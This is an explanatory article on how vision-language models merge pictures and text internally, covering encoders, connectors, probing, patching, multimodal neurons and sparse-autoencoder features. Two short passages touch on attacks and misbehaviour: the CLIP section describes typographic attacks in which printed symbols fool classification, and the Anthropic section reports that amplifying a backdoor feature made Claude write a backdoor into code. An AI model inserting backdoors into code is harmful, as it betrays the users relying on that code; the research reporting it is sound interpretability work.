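# How vision-language models combine images and text internally

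## How a picture enters a language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes pictures and text as input. Researchers call each kind of input a modality. The models covered here produce text in reply, and people use them to ask about photographs, read charts and receipts, or find the right button on a screenshot. Most combine a language model, which on its own handles only text, with an image encoder, a second network that turns the picture into a form the language model can process along with the words.

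Both parts are neural networks, which are long calculations made of multiplications and additions. Training gradually adjusts their stored numbers, called weights or parameters, until the output fits a huge set of examples. Engineers choose how the networks are connected, but not the values of the billions of weights. A published model's design therefore shows where it could combine picture and text, but finding out where it actually does so takes experiments. Most of the evidence comes from models with roughly 2 to 90 billion parameters that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. It may not hold for larger models.

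### From pixels to image tokens

Suppose a model receives a photo of a red square and a blue circle, with the question "What colour is the square?" The computer stores the photo as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The model first cuts this grid into patches. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained the models in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* on pictures of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 14 × 14, which gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. Each patch is a list of 588 numbers, three for each of its 196 pixels. A patch from the middle of the square is entirely red, so it doesn't show whether the shape is a square or a circle.

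The image encoder supplies the missing context. It is usually a Vision Transformer, a stack of layers (27 in the encoder that Brown and colleagues used) that represents each patch as a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer updates every patch's vector with information from all the other patches. By the last layer, the vector for that red patch can also encode that the patch belongs to something with four corners. The encoder's vectors differ in length and layout from those the language model uses, so a small trained network, the connector, maps each one into the language model's input space to produce the image tokens.

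Words take a shorter road. A tokenizer splits the question into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, here probably six: the five words and the question mark. Each piece has its own row in a table of learned vectors, the embedding matrix, and the model looks up the six rows. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, describe the combined input as one sequence, with the image tokens in front of the words. For the example it is

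$$\big(\,\text{proj}(\mathbf{v}_1),\ \text{proj}(\mathbf{v}_2),\ \dots,\ \text{proj}(\mathbf{v}_{256}),\ \mathbf{e}_1,\ \dots,\ \mathbf{e}_6\,\big),$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$, proj is the connector and the $\mathbf{e}$'s are the word vectors. That makes 256 + 6 = 262 vectors of equal length in a single row, leaving aside a few formatting tokens.

### Inside the layers

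The language model is also a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each position in the row has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it:

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{attention}_i + \text{MLP}_i .$$

Because the layers add, whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it.

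Attention is the part that moves information between positions. A layer has many attention heads, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query $\mathbf{q}$, a key $\mathbf{k}$ and a value $\mathbf{v}$. The query describes what would be useful at this position, the key describes what a position has to offer, and the value is the content that gets passed along when the two match. For position $i$ the head computes

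$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \mathbf{W}_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, \mathbf{v}_j ,$$

with $d$ the length of a key and $\mathbf{W}_O$ one more learned matrix. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. A head at the word "square" could, for instance, have a query that matches the keys of image tokens on the square, and so fetch "red" from them.

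The sums run only over positions up to $i$ because a language model writes from left to right, with each position drawing only on itself and earlier ones. This is called causal order. When the picture comes before the question, no information from the question reaches the image tokens. At any given layer, the vector for the red patch is the same whether the user asks about the square's colour or the number of circles, so any selection that depends on the question has to happen at the text positions.

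The strict order has exceptions. Brown and colleagues let image tokens attend to one another in both directions, though still not to the text after them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes training LLaVA, an early and much-studied VLM, with the picture sometimes before and sometimes after the first question. When the question comes first, the image tokens can attend to it.

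After attention, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. In the simplest version, neuron $n$ computes one number, $a_n = \varphi(\mathbf{w}_n \cdot \mathbf{h})$, which is large when the position's current vector $\mathbf{h}$ matches the neuron's input pattern $\mathbf{w}_n$. The function $\varphi$ suppresses poor matches. The neuron then adds $a_n \mathbf{u}_n$ to the residual stream, where $\mathbf{u}_n$ is a fixed output vector. Studies of "multimodal" neurons differ in whether they test the inputs that activate a neuron or the words that its output vector makes more likely.

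After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every entry in the vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities, and "red" should have the highest if the model has worked correctly.

### Four ways to join pictures and text

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the oldest of the designs in this comparison. CLIP has two encoders trained together, one for pictures and one for captions. Each produces a single vector, a linear projection takes both vectors into a joint space, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well they match. Contrastive training takes a batch of N picture–caption pairs and raises the similarity of the N true pairs while lowering that of the N² − N false ones. The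 training set was 400 million pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. CLIP cannot generate text, so it cannot answer the question about the square, but it can rank "a red square and a blue circle" against other captions. The picture and the words interact only in the final comparison of their vectors. CLIP matters here mostly because many later VLMs use its image encoder.

LLaVA is the standard example of the connector design. Liu and colleagues joined CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna with a single matrix, $\mathbf{H} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{Z}$. They first froze both networks and trained only $\mathbf{W}$, on 595,000 picture–caption pairs. Then, with the encoder still frozen, they trained $\mathbf{W}$ and the language model together on 158,000 samples of questions and answers. Text-only GPT models had written these samples from captions and object coordinates. *Comparison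 Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes LLaVA-1.5, which later experiments often use, as having a two-layer connector and an encoder for pictures of 336 × 336 pixels. With patches of 14 × 14 pixels, that makes 576 image tokens. Alibaba's Qwen-VL family uses the same design with refinements. The language model has to change surprisingly little. When Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector for nine pairings of encoder and language model, an automatic judge gave the resulting captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, against 8.5 for the fully trained Qwen2-VL-7B.

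DeepMind's Flamingo feeds the picture into a frozen language model through new cross-attention layers placed between the existing layers, leaving the sequence of text tokens unchanged. In the new layers, the queries come from the text positions, and the keys and values come from the picture. A learned gate scales what each new layer adds. The gate starts at zero, so the language model initially behaves exactly as it did before. In *Flamingo* (2022), the researchers put a cross-attention layer before every block of the 3-billion-parameter version, every fourth block of the 9-billion version and every seventh block of the largest, at 80 billion. Meta's team used the same approach in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with cross-attention after every fourth self-attention layer, which adds about 100 billion parameters to the 405-billion-parameter model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization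 Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) contrasts Llama 3.2 Vision, which also uses cross-attention, with LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, which take image vectors as extra input tokens. In a cross-attention model, the picture has no positions in the residual stream, so a method that follows an image token up through the language model's layers cannot be applied.

Chameleon, also from Meta, is an example of a model that learns from both modalities from the start. A tokenizer turns the picture into discrete codes, the codes get rows in the same embedding matrix as the word pieces, and one transformer trains on the mixture. In *Mind the Gap No More*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write that a connector model computes $H = C(E_m(X))$, with an encoder $E_m$ and a connector $C$, while a single-vocabulary model computes $H = E(X)$, with the same embedding table $E$ that it uses for text.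 They count Fuyu among the single-vocabulary models, which looks like a mistake, since Fuyu has no picture codes. Brown and colleagues class it as encoder-free, meaning that it projects raw patches straight into the language model.

The label "native multimodal" is looser still. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) uses it for joint training that extended an existing text model. A model can be trained on pictures early and still have an encoder, or have no encoder and be trained on pictures later. Brown and colleagues call the first layer in which image and text tokens can interact the fusion boundary. A model's design determines where that boundary is, but not the layer at which the trained model makes use of that interaction.

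### What is public about the models of 2026

Recent open-weight models differ most in their image encoders. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. Its image encoder has only 401 million, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. Brown and colleagues report that Moonshot trained the encoder from scratch together with the language model. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, is the same model with further training.

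*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's family of five models, four with a frozen image encoder and one without. The encoder has 150 million parameters in the two smallest models and 550 million in the two largest, and the maximum number of image tokens can be set to one of five values from 70 to 1,120. The 12-billion-parameter model instead uses a single matrix of 35 million parameters to project patches of 48 × 48 pixels directly into the language model, which has to recognize shapes such as squares itself.

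*Youtu-VL 2.0* (Tencent's Youtu Foundation Model Team, 2026) reuses Qwen3-VL's encoder and merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token. It omits Qwen3-VL's injection of features from the encoder's intermediate layers. The same team's survey of recent designs describes DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as trained jointly with a dedicated vision encoder, and Meta's Muse Glimmer as a language model paired with a perception encoder.

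Some of these models also use the attention described above in only some of their layers. In Kimi K3, only 24 of the 93 layers compare a query with the keys of individual earlier positions. The other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size. Youtu-VL 2.0 has three summary layers for every attention layer. Findings from LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen2.5-VL, where every layer of the language model has ordinary attention, may not carry over to these models. Outsiders cannot run most of the experiments below on closed models such as Claude or the GPT series, because the methods need the weights or the internal vectors.

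### How researchers look inside

A linear probe is the simplest way to test whether the image token in the middle of the square carries the square's colour. The researcher collects the vector at that position for thousands of pictures with known colours, trains a classifier that only takes weighted sums of the vector's entries, and tests it on new pictures. High accuracy shows that the colour is easy to read from the vector, but not that the model uses it, since colour is also easy to read from the raw pixels. If the probe fails, the vector may still carry the colour in a form that weighted sums can't recover.

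The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the vector came from the last layer, and lists the vocabulary entries with the highest scores. If the token on the square yields "red" at a middle layer, its vector already points towards that word. Krojer and colleagues describe the lens as a linear probe that takes its weights from the unembedding matrix. They object that its answers can only be vocabulary entries, often fragments of words, and that it always compares against the *output* vectors, so it tends to work best in late layers. Gibberish from an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the vector means nothing.

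Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for cleaner units. An SAE learns to rewrite a vector as a short sum,

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_n f_n(\mathbf{h})\, \mathbf{d}_n ,$$

in which only a few of the $f_n$ are above zero for any one input. Each direction $\mathbf{d}_n$ is a candidate feature, and researchers name it by looking at what activates it. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), the researchers trained SAEs on the smallest Gemma 4 model, at layer 26 of 35, on the 280 image-token positions of each of 50,000 pictures. The vectors there have 1,536 entries and the dictionary has 6,144 features, of which some variants allow 64 at a time. An SAE is only as broad as its training data. These pictures came without any text prompt, so the dictionary alone cannot reveal whether a feature for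 red also responds to the word. The sum is approximate as well, and a feature with a convincing name may have no effect on the answer.

To find out what affects the answer, researchers have to interfere with the calculation. Attention knockout sets chosen scores $\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j$ to minus infinity, which makes the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ zero. For example, researchers might block attention from the last position to all image tokens in layers 10 to 15 and check whether the probability of "red" drops. If it does, the intact model relied on that route. If it doesn't, the colour may have reached the last position in an earlier layer or through the word "square". Knockout also doesn't show *what* information travelled along the route. The summary layers of a model like Kimi K3 have no such weights, so the method would have to be adapted for them.

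Causal patching tests what information a vector carries. The researcher runs the model on a second photo, identical except that the square is green, saves its internal vectors, and then reruns the first photo with one saved vector replacing the original. If the answer changes from "red" to "green", that vector carried the colour in a form the later layers use. This is the most informative of the five methods for locating information, but a null result is again hard to interpret, because swapping one image token may do nothing when dozens of neighbouring tokens still carry red. The outcome also depends on the pair of photos, and mixing two runs can create a state that never arises in normal use.

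### Three questions under one word

"Integration" can mean that images and text share representations, so that the same neuron or direction represents red whether the input is a red patch or the word "red". Probes, the logit lens and SAEs provide evidence about this. Integration can also mean the route through positions and layers by which the colour gets from the patches to the place where the answer forms. Researchers trace this route with knockout and patching.

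Or it can mean that the output depends on the two inputs jointly. The right answer changes to "blue" if the colours in the photo are swapped, and it also changes if the photo stays the same but the question is about the circle, so neither input determines the answer alone. By contrast, a model asked for the colour of a banana may well write "yellow" without using the picture. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) probe for this by replacing all the vectors of one modality with noise of matching mean and spread, then comparing the model's answers with those it gives to the full input. The formal definition of an interaction comes later.

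A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. CLIP places the photo and its caption close together in a joint space, yet no information passes between its encoders before the final comparison. A VLM could always name the square's colour correctly while representing red in unrelated ways in pictures and text, as long as its last layers turn both into the same word. And attention may carry the banana's colour to the last position even if the model would have written "yellow" without it.

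## Neurons that respond to the same idea in pictures and in words

The simplest form of shared representation between pictures and text would be a single neuron that is active for both a photo of a spider and the word "spider". Neuroscientists had found cells like this in human patients before machine-learning researchers began to look for them in neural networks.

### Concept cells in the brain

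In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded neurons in eight people with epilepsy as they looked at about 90 pictures. Doctors had already implanted electrodes in these patients to find the source of their seizures. One cell in a patient's right hippocampus responded to photos of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to photos of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. It also responded to the letters "Halle Berry", which look nothing like her face, so a shared visual detail can't explain the response. In another patient, a recording site responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

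Few cells behaved like this. Of 993 recorded units (a unit is one cell, or a few that the electrode can't tell apart), 132 responded to at least one picture. Only eight of those responded to pictures of a particular person or thing and to the matching name, but to no other name. Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against concluding that each cell stands for one thing. A half-hour session covers a tiny share of what a person could recognise, so a cell that responds to one of the pictures shown probably responds to other things too. Their best-known example, a cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston, also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*.

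Neuroscientists now call these concept cells. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) counted a unit as a concept cell only if it responded to exactly one of the pictures shown and also to its written name. Of the 1,415 units they recorded in 17 patients, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the name.

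Spoken names can test whether a neuron responds to the same idea through more than one sense, since pictures and written names both rely on sight. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a 2009 report of a hippocampal neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey, her written name and her spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg.

### The Spider-Man neuron in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for the same behaviour in CLIP. They studied a version whose image encoder is a convolutional network, which scans the picture with small learned filters and is an older design than the Vision Transformer. They mainly used two methods. They ran a large collection of pictures through the network and looked at those that activated a given neuron most. They also adjusted the pixels of an input, step by step,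 until the neuron's activation was as high as possible.

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh used the picture collection to find the Spider-Man neuron, number 244 in the second-to-last layer. It responds to photos of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to pictures of the text "spider". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares it with the Halle Berry cell. The team found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but found one for *Friends* that responds to her.

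Another neuron, number 1330, responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". This helps explain why, as OpenAI reported, CLIP classified a photo of a dog with dollar signs on it as a piggy bank. CLIP classifies a photo by comparing its vector with the vectors of candidate labels, and the activations in the last layers determine the photo's vector. The dollar signs activate neuron 1330, as a piggy bank would, and so move the photo's vector towards that of the label "piggy bank". OpenAI reported that handwritten words in a photo often fool CLIP too, and named these errors typographic attacks. The dollar signs may well activate other neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error comes from neuron 1330.

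All of these neurons are in the image encoder, which never processes typed words, either in CLIP or in a VLM that reuses the encoder. The "text" that neuron 244, the Spider-Man neuron, responds to is a picture of a word. The neuron is therefore evidence that an image encoder trained on captions learns to recognize printed words, and that it represents some of them with the same neurons as the matching photos. It provides no evidence about how a VLM combines a photo with a typed question.

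### From picture to word inside a language model

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for these neurons in the language model instead. Their VLM combined GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, with BEIT, an image encoder trained on pictures without captions. Both stayed frozen while a single linear layer connecting them was trained on captioning. GPT-J received 196 image tokens and the words "A picture of", and generated the rest of the caption.

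GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each, about 459,000 in total. To find the ones that matter for a caption, Schwettmann and colleagues took its first noun, $c$, and gave every neuron $n$ a score at every image position $p$:

$$g_{n,c} = z_{n,p}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_{n,p}} .$$

Here $z_{n,p}$ is how well the vector at that position matches the neuron's input pattern, before the function $\varphi$ acts on it, and $y_c$ is the logit of the noun. If the noun is "horse", the derivative is the rate at which the "horse" logit rises with $z$. Multiplying it by $z$ estimates how far the logit would fall if $z$ dropped to zero, which would silence the neuron. With $z = 2$ and a derivative of 0.01, the score is 0.02. A neuron scores high only if it both responds strongly to the picture and influences the word. One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives, so the method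 takes little compute. The estimate assumes that the logit changes linearly as $z$ falls to zero, and Schwettmann and colleagues call it a rough heuristic.

They then multiplied each top neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see which words it promotes. Unit 2019 in layer 14 is active on horses and promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Most of the top neurons lie between layers 5 and 10. Only half of the 100 highest-scoring neurons per picture promote mainly English words, and the rest promote fragments and punctuation. Each neuron's contribution is small. The highest score in the seven pictures they list in full is 0.021, and changing a logit by that amount shifts the odds of a word by about 2 per cent.

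The neurons have a much larger effect together than individually. Silencing the 6,400 highest-scoring ones, 1.4 per cent of the total, cut the probability of the noun by 80 per cent on average, while silencing 6,400 random neurons in the same layers hardly changed it. Some of this effect is expected, because the score selects neurons by their estimated influence on that word. The result confirms that the estimate works, but it doesn't show whether these neurons specialise in pictures or would promote "horse" just as much in a text about riding.

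Schwettmann and colleagues also asked whether the linear layer had already turned the picture into words before GPT-J's first layer. For each image token, they looked up the five closest entries in the embedding matrix. For one patch of a photo of a snowboarder, these were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". Over 1,000 pictures, the words found this way scored an average of 19.17 on an automatic measure of how well text fits a picture, against 19.22 for the neighbours of random vectors and 23.62 for GPT-J's captions. They concluded that the translation happens deeper in the network. However, the content may be there in a form that this test can't recover, and later work on reading image tokens has reached a different conclusion.

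### Changing what the neurons write

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, used LLaVA and a similar model, InstructBLIP, and measured neurons at the last position, where the model is about to write the next word. Because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, a neuron's direct contribution to the logit of word $t$ is simply

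$$s_{n,t} = a_n \,(\mathbf{W}_U \mathbf{u}_n)_t ,$$

its activation times the score that the unembedding matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$ gives its output vector for that word. For a photo of a church, LLaVA's top neuron promotes "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". These neurons lie mostly in the later layers. That is partly a result of the formula, which gives no credit to a neuron that works through other neurons further up, whereas the derivative in Schwettmann and colleagues' score includes such indirect effects.

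Pan and colleagues changed LLaVA's caption of a tree against a blue sky by adding random noise to the output vectors of just five neurons. When they added noise to the neurons for "sky" or "leaves", that word disappeared and the caption stayed mostly fluent. Noise on the neurons for "tree" or "branches" turned the caption into gibberish, while noise on five random neurons had no effect. They then edited the output vectors so that the neurons promoted a chosen word over the original one. In both models, this changed "A white cat sleeping in a tree" to "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". When they edited "bird" into "cat" using one photo, LLaVA also wrote "cat" for a second photo of a bird, but its caption of a waterfall didn't change.

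The edits show that these neurons help to produce the word, but they are weaker evidence that the neurons process visual information. A language model also needs neurons that promote "church" when it writes about a priest without a picture, and a search at the last position would find those too. Some of the edited captions also suggest that the neurons affect word choice more than visual processing. When the target was "clock", InstructBLIP wrote "a white clock sleeping in a tree". The noun had changed, but the rest of the caption still described a cat.

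To tie neurons more closely to the object in the picture, Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, compared each photo with a copy from which they had digitally removed the object. They worked with MiniGPT-4, another VLM from 2023. First they kept neurons whose activation at some image token was clearly higher with the object present. From these they kept the ones with a high activation-times-derivative score for the object's name. Then they added noise to the chosen neurons' activations, leaving the weights alone, and checked whether the object vanished from the caption and whether captions of other pictures still named *their* objects. They ran the same test on neurons chosen by the two earlier methods:

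| Neurons chosen with the method of | Where most of them lie | Object vanished from its caption | Other objects still named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | early layers | 74.6% | 37.4% |
| Pan and colleagues | last layer | 37.2% | 73.5% |
| Sato and Takagi | middle to late layers | 77.1% | 69.6% |

Adding noise to the neurons chosen by Sato and Takagi's method changed the caption for an image of a brown bear on a rocky outcrop, which then described "a large, dark-haired man" standing there. The same noise on neurons chosen by Schwettmann and colleagues' method produced a long run of the letter R.

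The comparison puts Pan and colleagues' method at a disadvantage. Their method looks for neurons at the last position, but Sato and Takagi applied both it and the noise at the image tokens. They also set their thresholds by hand for each picture and used very large noise, scaled by 40, 80 or 120, while the activation differences they looked for started at between 0.8 and 2.5. Still, three reasonable methods pick neurons in three different parts of a network, so a claim such as "the multimodal neurons are in layers 5 to 10" depends as much on the method as on the model.

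### Three meanings of "multimodal neuron"

The neuroscientists and Goh and colleagues test whether a neuron is active both for a picture of something and for its name. Schwettmann and colleagues add a test of whether the neuron is active on part of a picture and has an output vector that promotes a word for what is there. The experiments with silencing, noise and edits test whether interfering with the neuron changes the word the model writes.

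A neuron that activates whenever a picture contains the printed word "spider" fails the response test if it never activates for a spider itself. If this neuron is in a language model and promotes "spider", it passes the conversion test because it turns pixels into a word, and it will probably pass the contribution test whenever the caption mentions what is printed. The Spider-Man neuron passes the response test only if pictures of words count as text. If the test requires typed input, no neuron in CLIP's image encoder can pass.

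A neuron that is active for horses, for rulers and for the printed word "horse" passes any response test that only looks for a matching picture and word. For this reason, Niediek and colleagues excluded 25 units that responded to more than one stimulus. The result of a conversion test depends on the picture, because the neuron's output vector is fixed. It promotes the same words for a ruler as for a horse, and they fit only one of the two. A contribution test rules out very few neurons. Unit 15864 in layer 9 of GPT-J has one of the 20 highest attribution scores for five of the seven pictures that Schwettmann and colleagues list, even though it promotes "lihood", "Advertisements" and a marker that opens comments in computer code. The other top neurons for those pictures promote words about tennis, houses or rivers. Schwettmann and colleagues checked selectivity separately and found that the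 neurons that promote real words were more active on pictures of their own category than on pictures of nine others.

All three studies of language models measured the models' neurons on pictures. Those measurements don't show whether the neurons that lead the model to write "church" for a photo also respond when a user types "church", which is the most important question about shared representations.

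### Whether the neuron is the right unit

OpenAI found that CLIP could often recognise that a photo was taken in San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco neuron, nor any simple combination of neurons for "California" and "city". They suspected that the information was in a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, or in something more complicated. If a network represents many concepts as overlapping patterns, a typical neuron takes part in several of them, so its responses will look jumbled when it is studied alone.

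Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, put numbers on this. Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the pictures are that activate a given unit. They rescale the unit's activations over a large set of pictures so that they run from 0 to 1, and write $\tilde a_n$ for picture $n$. A separate image encoder supplies the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of each pair of pictures. The score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by how strongly *both* pictures activate the unit:

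$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m} .$$

Two photos of parrots might have a similarity of 0.9, and a photo of a ruler might have a similarity of 0 to each. A unit with activation 1 for both parrots and 0 for the ruler scores 0.9. If the ruler also activates it fully, all three pairs count equally and the score drops to 0.9 / 3 = 0.3. When people saw the top pictures of two units and chose the more focused set, their choice matched the score in 82.8 per cent of cases.

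In the five places where Pach and colleagues measured a CLIP Vision Transformer, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best feature of an SAE trained on the same vectors scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the place and the SAE's type and size. Even an SAE with no more features than the vector has entries reached at least 0.57, so the improvement doesn't require a larger dictionary.

The gap between SAE features and neurons is real but probably smaller than it looks. The "neurons" in this comparison are single entries of the residual stream or of CLIP's final vector, and nothing in the network's design gives a single entry its own meaning. Goh and colleagues studied units in a different network, after a function that sets negative values to zero. The rescaling also puts the original entries at a disadvantage. They take both positive and negative values, so an average picture lands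 near the middle of the range, and the score is close to the average similarity of all the pictures, whatever the top ones show. An SAE feature is zero for most pictures, so only its top pictures count towards the score. The score also penalises a neuron for responding to both a photo of a spider and a picture of the letters "spider", as the Spider-Man neuron does, because an image encoder that compares appearances will rate the two as unlike each other.

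Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features have largely replaced neurons as the unit of study, in language models too, and the neuron searches in GPT-J and the first LLaVA are now mostly of historical interest. SAE features can also be used to control a model's output. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE after LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, fixed a feature for pencils at a high value at every image token, and asked for a love poem alongside a blank white picture. The model wrote a poem about pencils. Across 100 features, the added concept appeared in 48.7 per cent of outputs, and 42.4 per cent both contained it and followed the prompt. With a simpler steering method that uses the difference between average activations, these figures were 53.1 and 35.8 per cent. The control was imprecise at times: a feature for golden retrievers could produce a dog of any breed, and some features with a clear meaning had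 no clear effect on the output. Pach and colleagues trained and scored all of these features on pictures, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether a feature has a counterpart in text.

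## Features that pictures and text share

The neuron studies left open a question that also applies to features. Does the direction that represents "church" when the model receives a photo also represent it when the model receives the typed word?

### Three tests and a toy model

A feature has activation $f(\mathbf{h})$ on a vector $\mathbf{h}$. The weakest test of sharing is that $f$ is above zero for some picture and for some text, which a feature that is active on every picture and every comma would pass. A stricter test requires the feature to respond to the same content in both. For example, $f$ would be high for photos of churches and sentences about churches, and near zero for photos and sentences about other things. The strictest test requires that raising or silencing this feature changes the model's answers about churches, whether the church came as a photo or as words, and leaves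 its other answers the same.

Even a feature that passes the second test may not be shared. Suppose a tiny model uses vectors with four entries. A red picture gives (1, 0, 0, 0), a blue picture (0, 1, 0, 0), the word "red" (0, 0, 1, 0) and the word "blue" (0, 0, 0, 1). The picture and word vectors have no nonzero entries in common, but the direction (1, 0, 1, 0) is active for both forms of red and inactive for both forms of blue. This direction is the sum of two separate features, one for red pictures and one for the word "red", and a probe trained on pictures and words together would find it. Learning the direction from one modality and testing it on the other avoids this problem. A direction learned from the words alone would be (0, 0, 1, 0), which is inactive for a red picture.

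A linear map can also align the two halves of this toy model perfectly. It moves the first two entries of each picture's vector into the last two, which produces the matching word's vector. But unless the model itself applies such a map, its later layers need separate weights to use red from a picture and red from text. A researcher's ability to align two spaces is therefore weaker evidence of shared features than one direction that works for both.

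### Text features that respond to photos

Researchers at Anthropic learned features from text and then looked at them in images. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used only text to train three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model of early 2024. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features and took their input from the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together the active features explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the residual stream vectors. Most features did not closely match any single neuron. For 82 per cent of those checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

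The best-known feature is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and is also active on pictures of the bridge. Some features respond to a shared idea rather than a particular object. One for backdoors in software is active on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders and jewellery with a concealed USB drive, and on advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Another, for insecure code, is active on pictures of people bypassing security measures.

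Because the SAEs were trained only on text, the trick with (1, 0, 1, 0) can't explain these responses. Some of them might be responses to printed words in the pictures. An advertisement for a keylogger probably has the word "keylogger" on it, and a feature for text about backdoors might respond to that word. The response to a hidden camera is harder to explain this way.

Templeton and colleagues also found features that pass only the weakest test. When they searched for the features most active on a picture of the bridge, they kept finding some that were strongly active on many pictures, regardless of content. They removed these by dropping every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then ranked first, followed by two for places and phone numbers in San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

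The evidence that features respond to content matching their descriptions is much stronger for text than for pictures. For each of four features, including the bridge feature, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 pieces of text fitted the feature's description. The texts that strongly activated the feature did fit. For pictures they give only selected examples, so it is unclear whether the bridge feature is typical or one of a few that respond to both pictures and text. The steering experiments they describe use text prompts. With the bridge feature fixed at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, and with the backdoor feature raised, it wrote a backdoor into a program. A similar test with pictures would turn off the bridge feature while the model processes a photo of the bridge, and check whether the model can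 still name the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues also note that their dictionary is incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60 per cent of them. They add that they lack a rigorous way to check that the features capture what the model computes.

### Eyes and smiles without pixels

*Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025), a short note from Anthropic, covers the effects of features more fully, but only for drawings made of text. It studies ASCII art, which builds pictures from keyboard characters, and SVG, a format that describes a drawing in code as circles, lines and curves. The model receives both as ordinary text tokens, without pixels, an image encoder or a connector, so "modalities" in the title means kinds of text.

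Researchers found a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that is active on prose about eyes in several languages, on the @ signs that represent eyes in an ASCII face, and on the small circles that represent them in SVG code. They had removed all comments and labels that might identify the drawing. The feature depends on context. A lone @ doesn't activate it, but an @ below the top two lines of a head does, and an SVG circle activates it only after a larger circle has established the face. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the activation disappeared, because the model processes each token using only that token and those before it. Context can also mislead the model. In a drawing of a dog, after the researchers moved the curves of the mouth away from the eyes, the "mouth" feature was most active on the dog's red collar.

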